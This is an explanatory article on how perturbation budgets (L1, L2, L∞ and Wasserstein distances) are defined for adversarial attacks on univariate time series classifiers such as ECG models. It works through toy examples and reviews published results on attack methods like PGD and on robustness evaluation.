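# Choosing a perturbation distance for adversarial attacks on univariate time series

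## What is an adversarial perturbation, and why does its size need a definition?

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate alteration of an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. In the best-known version, the alteration is slight enough that a person would still recognise the input. Most early attacks on deep neural networks targeted image classifiers. Researchers later found the same weakness in classifiers of signals measured over time, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. To study slight alterations, researchers need a rule for what counts as slight. Usually, the rule is that the altered signal must lie within a stated distance of the original. Researchers can measure this distance in several ways, and an alteration that is small by one measure may be large by another.

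### Signals, classifiers and perturbations

A univariate time series is one quantity recorded at successive time steps, written x = (x_1, ..., x_n), where n is the number of steps. For example, according to RDocumentation's *ecg200*, the ECG200 dataset contains 200 heartbeats, each recorded as a series of n = 96 measurements. Of these, 133 are normal and 67 come from patients with myocardial infarction (a heart attack).

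A time series classifier takes such a list of numbers and returns a probability for each possible label, here "normal" or "infarction". Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. During training, a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and change the signal to increase the loss.

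That change is the perturbation δ, a second list of n numbers, and the altered signal is x + δ. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" of a model once it is in use. This definition sets no limit on size, but most research adds one. Otherwise, an attacker could overwrite a normal beat with a recording of an infarction, and the classifier would be correct to change its answer.

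### Threat models and budgets

A threat model states what an attacker knows and which changes are allowed. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute how the loss responds to a small change at each time step. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption; researchers make it to test a system against the worst case. In the black-box setting, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit signals and see the classifier's outputs. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. These goals are the same when the classifier has only two labels.

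*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formalises the attacker's power by giving each input a set of allowed perturbations. This set usually contains every perturbation δ whose size, under a chosen distance measure, is at most a number ε, called the budget.

Attack success rate is the fraction of attacked examples whose predicted label changes as the attack intends. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, use it to evaluate untargeted attacks on ECG classifiers, with perturbation budgets measured in Wasserstein distance (roughly, how much of a signal must move to other time steps, and how far). A success rate is almost meaningless without its budget, since an attack with a large enough budget will defeat almost any classifier.

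### Three norms on a five-step signal

The standard measures of size are the Lp norms, which work on δ step by step:

- L1 sums the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ_1| + ... + |δ_n|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ_1² + ... + δ_n²).
- L∞ is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|.

The first two are cases of one formula, ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), and L∞ is its limit as p grows.

Here are two ways to alter a toy heartbeat of five time steps, x = (0, 1, 3, 1, 0). The first is a ripple that moves every value by 0.2, alternately up and down. The second is a bump that raises the peak by 0.6 and leaves the other values unchanged.

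| Perturbation δ | Altered signal x + δ | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8, 3.2, 0.8, 0.2) | 1.0 | √0.20 ≈ 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Bump (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 3.6, 1, 0) | 0.6 | √0.36 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

The bump is the smaller change under L1, but the ripple is smaller under L2 and L∞. An L∞ budget of 0.5 allows the ripple and excludes the bump, and an L1 budget of 0.8 does the reverse.

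The same L∞ budget also allows more total change in a longer series. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can change every step by up to 0.1, so the absolute changes can add up to 2.4 over 24 steps and to 9.6 over the 96 steps of an ECG200 heartbeat.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual white-box method for spending a budget well. It alternates two operations. The gradient step changes the signal in a direction that raises the loss, and the projection brings the result back within the budget. Mądry and colleagues write the L∞ version as

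x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sgn(∇L(x^t, y)) ),

where x^t is the candidate signal after t rounds, y the correct label, α a small step size and Π the projection. The gradient ∇L contains one number per time step, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero). Discarding the magnitudes suits L∞, because this norm gives every time step its own allowance. To a first approximation, the loss rises fastest when each value uses the whole of its allowance in whichever direction helps.

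Projection under L∞ clips each value to the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. Values outside this range move to the nearest endpoint, and values inside it don't change.

Suppose the attacker perturbs the toy heartbeat with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.15, and the first gradient has signs (+, −, +, −, +). The first step gives (0.15, 0.85, 3.15, 0.85, 0.15), which is within budget, so clipping changes nothing. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at this new signal. If the sign at the peak has flipped, giving (+, −, −, −, +), the second step gives (0.30, 0.70, 3.00, 0.70, 0.30), which is clipped to (0.20, 0.80, 3.00, 0.80, 0.20). The attack continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the prediction changes. Repeating the step is worth the extra computation because a gradient is reliable only near the signal where it was computed, which is why the second step in this example reversed the first step's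 change at the peak.

PGD searches for a successful perturbation and can miss one that exists. Mądry and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final loss values clustered tightly with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, but granted that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist. When PGD fails, the classifier has withstood one strong search, but a successful perturbation may still exist.

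### What the distance stands in for

Researchers use the size of a perturbation, ‖δ‖, as a proxy for other properties. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that the usual definition assumes every input within ε of the original keeps the original's true label, meaning the label a competent human would give it. If this holds, a changed prediction is an error. In many papers, a small distance is also meant to ensure that nobody would notice the change.

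Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separate "indistinguishable" perturbations from "content-preserving" ones. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter needs only the second kind, because viewers will put up with obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Similarly, a heartbeat recording with visible mains hum looks altered, yet a cardiologist may well reach the same diagnosis. Conversely, a hurried reader could overlook a slight lift in the stretch after the main spike, even though it can be a sign of infarction.

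Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people notice a perturbation also depends on how long they have to look and whether they have a reason to search for differences. They add that Lp norms are a poor proxy for what people see. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change in any Lp norm. They also looked for a real system where an attacker had to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from a subtle change, but can usually accept a somewhat more noticeable one.

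The label assumption can fail within a budget that researchers actually use. Tramèr and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change of L∞ size up to 0.4. They then altered images by hand, within that same limit, until people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with the human readers on 12% of these images. The guarantee still held, but the classifier kept its old answer when the right answer had changed. A budget of 0.4 is large for pixels that run from 0 to 1, and images of digits differ from heartbeat recordings, so the figure does not carry over to ECGs, although the mechanism does.

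A better distance would reduce the problem, but constructing a perfect one is generally impractical. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then label any new signal correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example. Anyone who chooses a distance for heartbeats is therefore choosing an imperfect one, and needs to say which of the two aims it is for.

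### How the image methods reached time series

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, applied two image attacks to time series almost unchanged. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single sign step of size ε, and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and clips after each, as PGD does. They attacked a residual network, a standard deep architecture, trained on each of 85 datasets from the UCR archive, the field's common collection of benchmarks. On average, FGSM cut accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%. On a dataset of spectrographs from Spanish and French hams, BIM cut accuracy from 80% to 21%. The altered signals also reduced the accuracy of a second network, whose internals the attack had never used, by an average of 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM.

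These experiments used a budget of ε = 0.1 under L∞, which the team set heuristically, following the image papers. But on a dataset of Italian power demand with only 24 time steps, both attacks needed an ε of 0.3 or more to fool the network on the example the team plotted. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute the resistance of short series to the smaller total perturbation these series allow, which matches the arithmetic for L∞ above.

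Recent papers still use the inherited attacks and L∞ budgets. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, again fixes ε = 0.1 under L∞, across 128 univariate UCR datasets. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, describe FGSM, its iterative form and PGD as standard baselines, and also use an L∞ budget for their own attack. PGD is also a comparison attack in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), with a success rate of 0.946 in one test on ECG data. However, *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) objects that the perturbations in existing methods may not be appropriate for all time series.

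### What depends on the choice

The choice of distance determines which attacks count. Kroll notes that earlier studies used budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, some under L∞ and some under L2, and that some reported attack success rates while others reported lost accuracy. Their results are hard to compare because a signal that counts as a successful attack in one study may not be allowed in another.

The choice of distance can also reverse a ranking of classifiers. Suppose classifier A changes its answer on the toy heartbeat when the peak exceeds 3.55, and classifier B changes its answer when the sum x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4 + x_5, which starts at 1, exceeds 1.9. An attack with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can raise the peak only to 3.5, but it can raise the sum by 2.5, so it can fool B but not A. An attack with an L1 budget of 0.8 can raise the peak to 3.8 but the sum only to 1.8, so it can fool A but not B.

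Measured robustness on real data can also depend heavily on which changes are allowed. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested a network that reads two-channel beam-loss signals at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It classified 93.9% of the unaltered test signals correctly. They measured robust accuracy, here the share of test signals on which PGD found no allowed change that altered the prediction. Robust accuracy was 79.4% when the allowed changes were defined on the raw signal, as plausible sensor noise partly shared between the channels. It was 9.5% when they were defined as a plain L∞ ball around the rescaled signal that the network receives.

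Most of that gap is an artefact. The rescaling gives each channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the L∞ ball also contains signals without these properties, which no sensor reading could produce. When Fink and colleagues checked every supposed adversarial example against the real pipeline and the intended threat model, the 0.095 rose to 0.767. This result is therefore stronger evidence about where to measure distance than about which norm to use. Even without any artefact, doubling the budget lowered robust accuracy from 0.794 to 0.392.

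Certified defences also depend on the choice of distance, because they prove that no perturbation within a stated radius can change the classifier's answer, and that radius is measured in a particular distance. A certificate for the toy heartbeat at L∞ radius 0.2 covers the ripple and every other change that moves no value by more than 0.2. It doesn't cover the bump, which might still change the answer even though it is smaller than the ripple in L1.

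## Why do norm bounds taken from image research fit time series poorly?

Time series researchers took L∞ budgets from image research, along with the assumption that people rarely notice small changes. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, for example, limits the L∞ size of a perturbation so that it is "not easily detectable". Critics doubt that this reasoning applies to signals. They object that a small shift in time gives a large norm, that norms do not depend on the order of the changes, that a smooth drift and a jagged pattern can have the same L∞ norm, and that a norm budget can be large enough to include signals from another class.

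### Four test perturbations

Four simple perturbations make these complaints easier to check. Each applies to a signal of 96 steps, the length of an ECG200 heartbeat.

- (a) The offset raises every value by 0.1.
- (b) The alternating pattern changes the values by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and so on.
- (c) The moved peak takes a peak of height 2, one step wide on a flat baseline, and places it one step later.
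- (d) The spike raises the value at step 48 by 0.1 and leaves the rest alone.

| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Offset | 9.6 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| (b) Alternating pattern | 9.6 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| (c) Moved peak | 4.0 | 2.83 | 2.0 |
| (d) Spike | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The offset and the alternating pattern are the same size under all three norms. The moved peak is by far the largest change under L2 and L∞, but not under L1.

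### Small shifts in time

The moved peak has an L∞ size of 2, which is the full height of the peak and twenty times the commonly used budget of 0.1. Deleting the peak would give 2 under all three norms, so under L1 and L2 removing a peak is a smaller change than moving it by one step. Moving the peak by 40 steps gives the same sizes as moving it by one (4, 2.83 and 2). A norm depends only on the differences between values at the same time step, so a moved peak counts as one missing peak and one extra peak, regardless of the distance between them.

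*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) gives the example of a signal whose frequency changes through the Doppler effect. Its Euclidean distance from the original is large, although the two are much alike. Wang and colleagues make the same point with two ECG signals that look similar and are close in Wasserstein distance but have a large L1 distance.

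The distance a shift produces depends on how steep the signal is, and a peak one step wide is the extreme case. If the peak instead rises to 2 over ten steps and falls back over the next ten, moving it by one step changes twenty values by 0.2 each. L∞ then drops to 0.2 and L2 to √0.8 ≈ 0.89, while L1 stays at 4. The objection to norm bounds is therefore strong for the main spike of a heartbeat and much weaker for the gentler waves around it, at least under L2 and L∞.

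Norm bounds taken from image research can exclude changes to a time series that a classifier ought to withstand. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* shows that such changes can cause misclassification. In each round, its attack inserts a point midway between two neighbouring pen positions and deletes a point elsewhere, so the sequence keeps its length. On lowercase letters, this cut a network's accuracy from 97.1% to 18.4%. Some characters changed class after a single round.

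The altered letters also looked more like the originals than PGD's did, averaging 0.81 against 0.62 on a structural similarity score where 1 means identical. But this comparison favours edits in time, because a drawn letter shows the pen's path but not its timing. On an ECG trace, time is the horizontal axis, so a reader could see a shift. PGD's low score may also be partly due to a generous perturbation budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that fools the classifier, scored 0.775 and cut accuracy to 5.96%. This shows that a norm-based attack need not leave heavy jitter, although the attack transferred poorly to networks it had not been built on.

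### The order of the changes

Reordering the entries of δ or flipping their signs leaves every Lp norm unchanged. There are 2^96 possible sign patterns for 96 changes of size 0.1, including the offset and the alternating pattern, and all of the resulting perturbations have the same three norms. The spike also has the same size, 0.1, whether it falls on the main peak of a heartbeat or on a flat stretch.

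This is also true of images, where a norm doesn't depend on which pixels change. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of image attacks, introduces its own measures of smoothness because its authors knew of no established ones for adversarial perturbations. One measure is based on the idea that further smoothing changes a smooth pattern little. In the test perturbations, for example, averaging each value with the next leaves the offset at 0.1 but turns the alternating pattern into zeros.

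Norms ignore order in images as well as in time series, so that alone cannot explain why they would suit images better. The usual explanation is that people look at the two kinds of data differently. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows an array of numbers between −1 and 1 as a grey-scale image and as a line curve, before and after a few of the numbers are changed by 0.1. The difference stands out much more in the curves. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds that changing one point of a series is like changing a whole line of an image. The altered point puts a visible kink in the curve, which is easier to notice than one altered pixel among thousands.

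Chen and colleagues also argue that people judge curves by their overall pattern. They cite two user studies in which similarity rankings from pattern-based measures, such as dynamic time warping (DTW), matched people's own rankings more closely than those from Euclidean distance did. These studies are evidence about which curves people consider alike, but the ranking task doesn't test whether people would notice a slight alteration.

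The order of changes can matter for a diagnosis even if nobody notices the perturbation. If an attacker changes only the 20 steps after the main spike of a heartbeat, by 0.1 each, 20 upward changes produce a lift of the kind that can indicate an infarction, while changes that alternate between up and down look like noise. Both perturbations have an L1 of 2, an L2 of 0.45 and an L∞ of 0.1. Baronov and colleagues list temporal dependence, smoothness and each application's feasibility requirements as constraints that are less prominent in images, and a limit on a norm enforces none of these.

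### Smooth drifts and jagged patterns

Another weakness of L∞ is that it does not reflect how many steps change. The spike alters one step and the offset alters 96, yet both have size 0.1. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three ECG curves. The blue and purple curves are both at an L∞ distance of 2.88 from the red one, but the purple curve looks much further away.

The picture supports a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that Wasserstein distance better reflects human perception. It is a single example that they chose, and they judged for themselves what looks further. The distance of 2.88 is almost 29 times the usual budget of 0.1, so the example doesn't show that two perturbations within a realistic budget look unequal. Some L∞ ties also disappear under other norms. The offset is 96 times as large as the spike under L1 and almost ten times as large under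 L2.

No Lp norm distinguishes the offset from the alternating pattern. This is a fault only if one of them is a worse alteration than the other, and researchers disagree about which is worse.

*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports that traditional attacks on ECG classifiers produce square waves that are not physiologically plausible. Gu and colleagues, on the other side of the disagreement, also see square waves in the output of the one-step attack FGSM. FGSM moves every value by the same amount, up or down depending on the gradient's sign, so the perturbation stays flat while the sign is constant and jumps when it flips.

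A square wave has both flat stretches and sudden jumps, and the two papers remove different parts of it. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* smooths the jumps by replacing each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of nearby steps. Gu and colleagues remove the flat stretches instead. They argue that people easily see a shift in level but take fast oscillation for noise, so their attack filters out the lowest quarter of the perturbation's frequencies. This filter would delete the offset completely and leave the alternating pattern almost untouched. Chen and colleagues also favor smoothness, and the offset scores zero on their measure, the best possible value. But the Wasserstein distance over time is 97 times as large for the offset as for the alternating pattern.

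Neither side has made this exact comparison. On an ECG dataset, one version of Gu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 83.5% of signals, close to PGD's 84.6%, while the low-frequency part of its perturbations was little more than half as large (2.27 against 4.10). But they assessed visibility with formulas, one of which measures low-frequency content, so they assumed that low-frequency changes are more visible, which is the point in dispute. Chen and colleagues asked human viewers, who usually preferred smooth perturbations to ones built to minimise L2. The L2 versions contained runs of small peaks that are almost impossible in a real cardiac rhythm, so they are a poor substitute for a fine, regular oscillation.

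Gu and colleagues attribute part of the artefact to the L∞ norm. They use an L2 budget, under which each value moves in proportion to its gradient instead of by a fixed amount, and argue that this leaves less low-frequency content. Since Chen and colleagues found implausible peaks under L2 as well, changing the norm may replace one artefact with another.

The processing applied before classification gives a clearer reason to distinguish the two patterns. The rescaling step used by Fink and colleagues, which is common for time series, subtracts each signal's mean. This removes the offset, so the classifier receives the same input as it would without the perturbation. The alternating pattern has a mean of zero, so this step does not remove it. ECG devices also normally filter out drift slower than 0.05 Hz, according to Chen and colleagues, which removes a constant offset too. In such systems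 the offset cannot change any prediction, but every norm gives it the same size as the alternating pattern, which might.

### Signals from another class

The fourth complaint may be the most serious. If the perturbation budget is large enough to include real signals from another class, a successful attack may not be evidence of a classifier error.

Belkhouja and colleagues report this overlap on WISDM, a dataset of phone accelerometer readings from activities such as walking and jogging. Some signals from different classes lie within an L2 distance of 2 of each other, yet PGD or FGSM needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of instances. Any budget large enough for these attacks to work reliably could therefore also turn some real signals into real signals of another class.

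Belkhouja and colleagues report this result in a single sentence and don't specify whether the attack budget is in L2 or L∞. The overlap exists either way, because two signals within 2 of each other in L2 are also within 2 in L∞. More seriously, they don't say how many pairs are this close, and a few unusual or mislabelled recordings would be enough to make the statement true. Even when a signal from another class lies within the budget, the attack may not move towards it. PGD follows the classifier's gradient and may stop at a signal that any person would still assign to the original class.

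The limited evidence from ECGs points that way. Chen and colleagues asked three cardiologists to label 12 original recordings and 36 altered versions, 12 of which came from an attack that minimised L2. All three gave every altered version the same label as its original. Chen and colleagues suggest this was probably because the cardiologists relied on the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes fell in the valleys. The recordings concerned irregular rhythms. A diagnosis of infarction might be easier to alter, because it depends on the shape of the beat.

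Belkhouja and colleagues also expect the overlap to harm adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked signals that keep their original labels. If some of those labels are wrong, the classifier learns errors. In their experiments, each training method based on the older attacks lowered accuracy on unaltered signals for at least one dataset. Wrong labels could explain this, but adversarial training can also reduce accuracy for other reasons.

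Distances other than norms can have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that never confuses classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Belkhouja and colleagues prefer DTW, but they prove that every signal within a given squared Euclidean distance is also within that DTW distance, so the same overlap remains when the numerical budget is the same. An alternative distance can do better only if attacks succeed at budgets small enough to exclude the other classes.

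### Where a norm describes the real disturbance

All four complaints apply when the norm is a proxy for something else, such as what people notice or what a signal means. In some applications, the norm describes the disturbance directly. For example, if a sensor can misread each value by up to 0.1, the possible recordings are exactly those within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of the true signal.

Fink and colleagues' collimator study is close to this case. A collimator removes stray particles from the beam, and operators rotate its crystal until two beam-loss monitors show that it is catching them. The classifier uses the monitors' signals to help find the right angle. The concern is that ordinary noise might hide the right angle or suggest a wrong one, so nobody has to be deceived.

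The monitors have two main sources of noise. Electronic readout errors are roughly independent at each time step, while fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors together. Fink and colleagues limit each part separately and write the perturbation at time t in channel c as

δ_(t,c) = ε_c^com · u_t^com + ε_c^ind · u_(t,c)^ind,

where every u lies between −1 and 1. The first term is common to both channels and the second is independent. They set the two budgets at 0.10 and 0.02 of each channel's standard deviation, as a cautious upper bound on the noise they had observed in normal operation.

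With two channels, this set is narrower than a plain L∞ ball because most of the disturbance has to move both channels in the same direction. A single channel has no such restriction, so the two terms together allow any change of at most 0.12 standard deviations per step, which is an ordinary L∞ budget. L∞ is therefore the correct description for a univariate signal with this kind of noise, provided one applies it to the raw signal.

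In this setting, the first three complaints are much weaker. A misread value doesn't move a peak in time, so the budget doesn't need to include shifts. Treating drifts and jagged patterns equally is also reasonable, since beam fluctuations can cause drifts and readout errors can cause jagged patterns. The L∞ budget is still a worst case, because it allows the errors in all 96 readings to fall on the same side. Independent errors with no bias would do this only about once in 2^95 recordings.

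A perturbation could still move a signal into another class, but here the budget is based on measured noise rather than on what an attack needs to succeed. After Fink and colleagues fine-tuned the network on PGD examples within these limits, its accuracy on unaltered signals rose by 0.4 percentage points and its robust accuracy by 6.8.

Whether a norm bound suits a time series depends on the application. An engineer can derive an L∞ budget from a sensor's noise, but there is no comparable measurement for guaranteeing that a cardiologist won't notice a change, because a cardiologist looks at the whole curve and doesn't allow a fixed error at each time step.

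## What does the Wasserstein distance measure on a one-dimensional signal?

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution of material into another, where work is the amount moved multiplied by the distance it travels. *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations* (Wessell, 2023), an honours thesis on ECG classifiers, explains it as moving a mound of earth to fill a hole. On a signal, the earth can represent the height of the curve at each time step. Moving a peak by 40 steps then takes 40 times as much work as moving it by one, whereas every Lp norm gives the two changes the same size. But the earth can also represent another quantity, so readers can't interpret an attack budget without knowing what is moved and how the result is scaled.

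### From transport plans to running totals

The Wasserstein distance W(u, v) compares two signals u and v that have n steps each, no negative values and the same total. A transport plan lists how much mass γ_ij moves from step i of u to step j of v, removing exactly u_i from each step i and delivering exactly v_j to each step j. Multiplying each mass by the number of steps it moves and adding the results gives Σ γ_ij · |i − j|. W(u, v) is the smallest value of this sum over all transport plans. This version is written W1. Other versions raise the distance moved to a power p and take the p-th root of the total.

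Finding the optimal transport plan is a linear programming problem. The number of unknowns is the product of the two signal lengths (Sambridge, Jackson and Valentine, 2022, *Geophysical inversion and Optimal Transport*), so two heartbeats of 96 steps give 9,216 unknowns. In one dimension, there is a much quicker method.

Consider the boundary between steps i and i + 1. If the first i steps of u hold more mass than the first i steps of v, the surplus has to cross this boundary to the right. If they hold less, the shortfall has to come across from the right. Either way, every plan carries at least |(u_1 + ... + u_i) − (v_1 + ... + v_i)| across, and each unit pays 1 for every boundary it crosses. The sum of these amounts over all boundaries is therefore a lower limit on the cost. A plan that keeps the mass in order, so that the leftmost unit of u fills the leftmost place in v and so on, never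 sends mass both ways across a boundary and reaches the limit exactly. Hence

W(u, v) = Σ_i |(u_1 + ... + u_i) − (v_1 + ... + v_i)|, for i from 1 to n.

The last term is zero because the totals are equal, and *Approximate Uniformity in Finite Convolution Models* (2026) leaves it out. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves the continuous version in the same two steps, first giving a lower bound that holds for every plan and then an ordered plan that attains it.

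For example, delaying the toy heartbeat (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) by one step gives (0, 0, 1, 3, 1). The running totals are (0, 1, 4, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 1, 4, 5), which differ by 0, 1, 3, 1 and 0. The distance is the sum of these differences, 5, which matches five units of mass each moving one step.

The formula depends only on the difference between the signals. For an original x and an altered signal x + δ, it becomes

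W(δ) = |δ_1| + |δ_1 + δ_2| + ... + |δ_1 + δ_2 + ... + δ_n|,

the sum of the absolute running totals of δ. This is the Wasserstein distance over time.

### How it relates to the Lp norms

The Wasserstein distance computed along the time axis is a norm of δ, although researchers usually present it as an alternative to norms. It is the L1 norm of the running totals of δ. Doubling δ doubles the distance, the triangle inequality holds, and the distance is zero only when every entry of δ is zero.

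W sets an upper limit on both L∞ and L1. Let S_i be the running total δ_1 + ... + δ_i, with S_0 = 0. Each change is δ_i = S_i − S_(i−1), so |δ_i| ≤ |S_i| + |S_(i−1)|. The right-hand side is at most W, so L∞ ≤ W. Summing over all steps counts each |S_i| at most twice, so L1 ≤ 2W. A peak of height 2 that moves by one step reaches both limits, with L∞ = W = 2 and L1 = 4.

Replacing an L∞ budget with a Wasserstein budget over time of the same size, such as 0.1, only removes perturbations. The moved peak still needs a budget of 2. Small shifts have a small Wasserstein distance only in comparison with other changes, such as slow drifts.

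The inequalities also rule out a common illustration of the distance, such as Wang and colleagues' pair of ECG signals that are close in Wasserstein distance but far apart in L1. If both distances use the same units and the mass moves along the time axis, L1 is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. Signals can still be close in L1 but far apart in Wasserstein distance, which can be as large as n times L1.

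### Amplitudes without their order

The results are very different if the mass lies along the amplitude axis. Each of the n values is then a point of mass 1/n at its amplitude, and W1 is the smallest average distance the points of one signal must move to match those of the other. According to *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), the distance in one dimension can be computed by comparing the values in sorted order, so W1 over amplitudes is the average absolute difference between the two sorted signals.

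Sorting the values discards their order in time. A heartbeat played backwards contains the same values as the original, so the distance between them is zero. The toy heartbeat is also at distance zero from (3, 1, 1, 0, 0), which does not look like a heartbeat. Thorpe, Park and colleagues (2016) note in *A Transportation L^p Distance for Signal Analysis* that this distance between histograms is not a true metric, since different signals can be at distance zero. This distance is popular for transferring colours between images, where the aim is to match the mix of colours.

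The Wasserstein distance over amplitudes is never larger than the perturbation's L∞ norm, while the distance over time is never smaller. For amplitudes, one possible transport plan matches each original value to the perturbed value at the same time step, which gives a mean absolute change of L1/n. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum over all plans, so it is at most L1/n, which is never larger than L∞. A reported Wasserstein distance below the L∞ norm of the same perturbation therefore cannot be the plain distance over time.

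The mass can also be spread over other quantities, such as frequency. *The Wasserstein-Fourier Distance for Stationary Time Series* (2019) does this to compare how two signals distribute their power across frequencies.

### The four test perturbations

The table gives both distances for the four test perturbations on a signal of 96 steps. The distance over amplitudes can depend on the original signal, so here the signal is flat at zero except for a peak of height 2 at step 48.

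| Perturbation | L1 | L∞ | Wasserstein over time | Wasserstein over amplitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Offset | 9.6 | 0.1 | 465.6 | 0.1 |
| (b) Alternating pattern | 9.6 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| (c) Moved peak | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| (d) Spike | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

The running totals of the offset rise from 0.1 to 9.6 in steps of 0.1 and add up to 465.6. The running totals of the alternating pattern return to zero at every second step, so they add up to only 48 × 0.1 = 4.8. The moved peak has a single nonzero running total, of size 2, which gives it the smallest Wasserstein distance of the four, although it is by far the largest under L2 and L∞.

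The Wasserstein distance is large for slow drifts and small for rapid alternation. This is partly because an offset raises the signal's total, but it also holds for drifts that leave the total unchanged. Adding 0.1 to the first half of the signal and subtracting 0.1 from the second half gives a distance of 230.4, which is 48 times that of the alternating pattern. Thorpe and colleagues likewise note that transport distances are insensitive to high-frequency changes because the mass has to travel only about one wavelength.

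The Wasserstein distance over time addresses the criticism that norms ignore the order of the changes. No norm can distinguish raising all 20 steps after the main spike by 0.1 from alternately raising and lowering them by 0.1. If these are steps 40 to 59, the Wasserstein distance is 95 for the uniform rise and 1 for the alternation.

Shifting a peak by a given number of steps produces a larger Wasserstein distance when the peak is wide. The values of the peak that rises to 2 over ten steps and falls back over the next ten add up to 20, so moving it by one step gives a distance of 20. A small delay of a broad wave can therefore produce ten times the distance of an equal delay of a sharp spike of the same height. Under every Lp norm, however, the one-step shift of the wide peak is no larger than that of the narrow peak.

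### Real disturbances in ECG recordings

Whether drifts should be assigned such a large distance depends partly on the noise in real recordings. *Intra-subject covariates of QT variability indices* divides ECG noise into baseline wander, power supply interference and residual muscle noise.

Baseline wander is a slow rise and fall of the whole trace. *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis* reports that breathing moves the baseline by about 15% of the signal's peak-to-peak height, at 0.15 to 0.3 Hz, so one cycle takes between three and seven seconds, several times as long as a heartbeat. *Robustness of electrocardiogram signal quality indices* reports that power supplies add a hum at 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the country. Muscle noise is small, irregular and fast, with frequencies from 5 to 2,000 Hz according to *Sleep Apnea Detection Based on Multi-Scale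 Residual Network*.

These disturbances have very different Wasserstein distances along the time axis, even when their amplitudes are equal. At 125 measurements per second, the rate Wang and colleagues give for ECG200, 96 steps last 0.77 seconds. At that rate, a 50 Hz hum with an amplitude of 0.1 produces a distance between 3 and 5, depending on where in the hum's cycle the beat begins. A 0.2 Hz wander with the same amplitude produces a distance of about 450 if the beat falls on a crest and about 70 if it is centred on a zero crossing. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rough stand-in for muscle noise, produce an average distance of about 50.

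A Wasserstein budget over time that allows breathing at its full size would also allow almost any other change, including removing the signal's only feature. On the test signal, which has a peak of 2, lifting the whole beat by 15% of the peak's height, or 0.3, produces a distance of about 1,400. Deleting the peak produces a distance of 98, and moving it to any other step produces at most 96.

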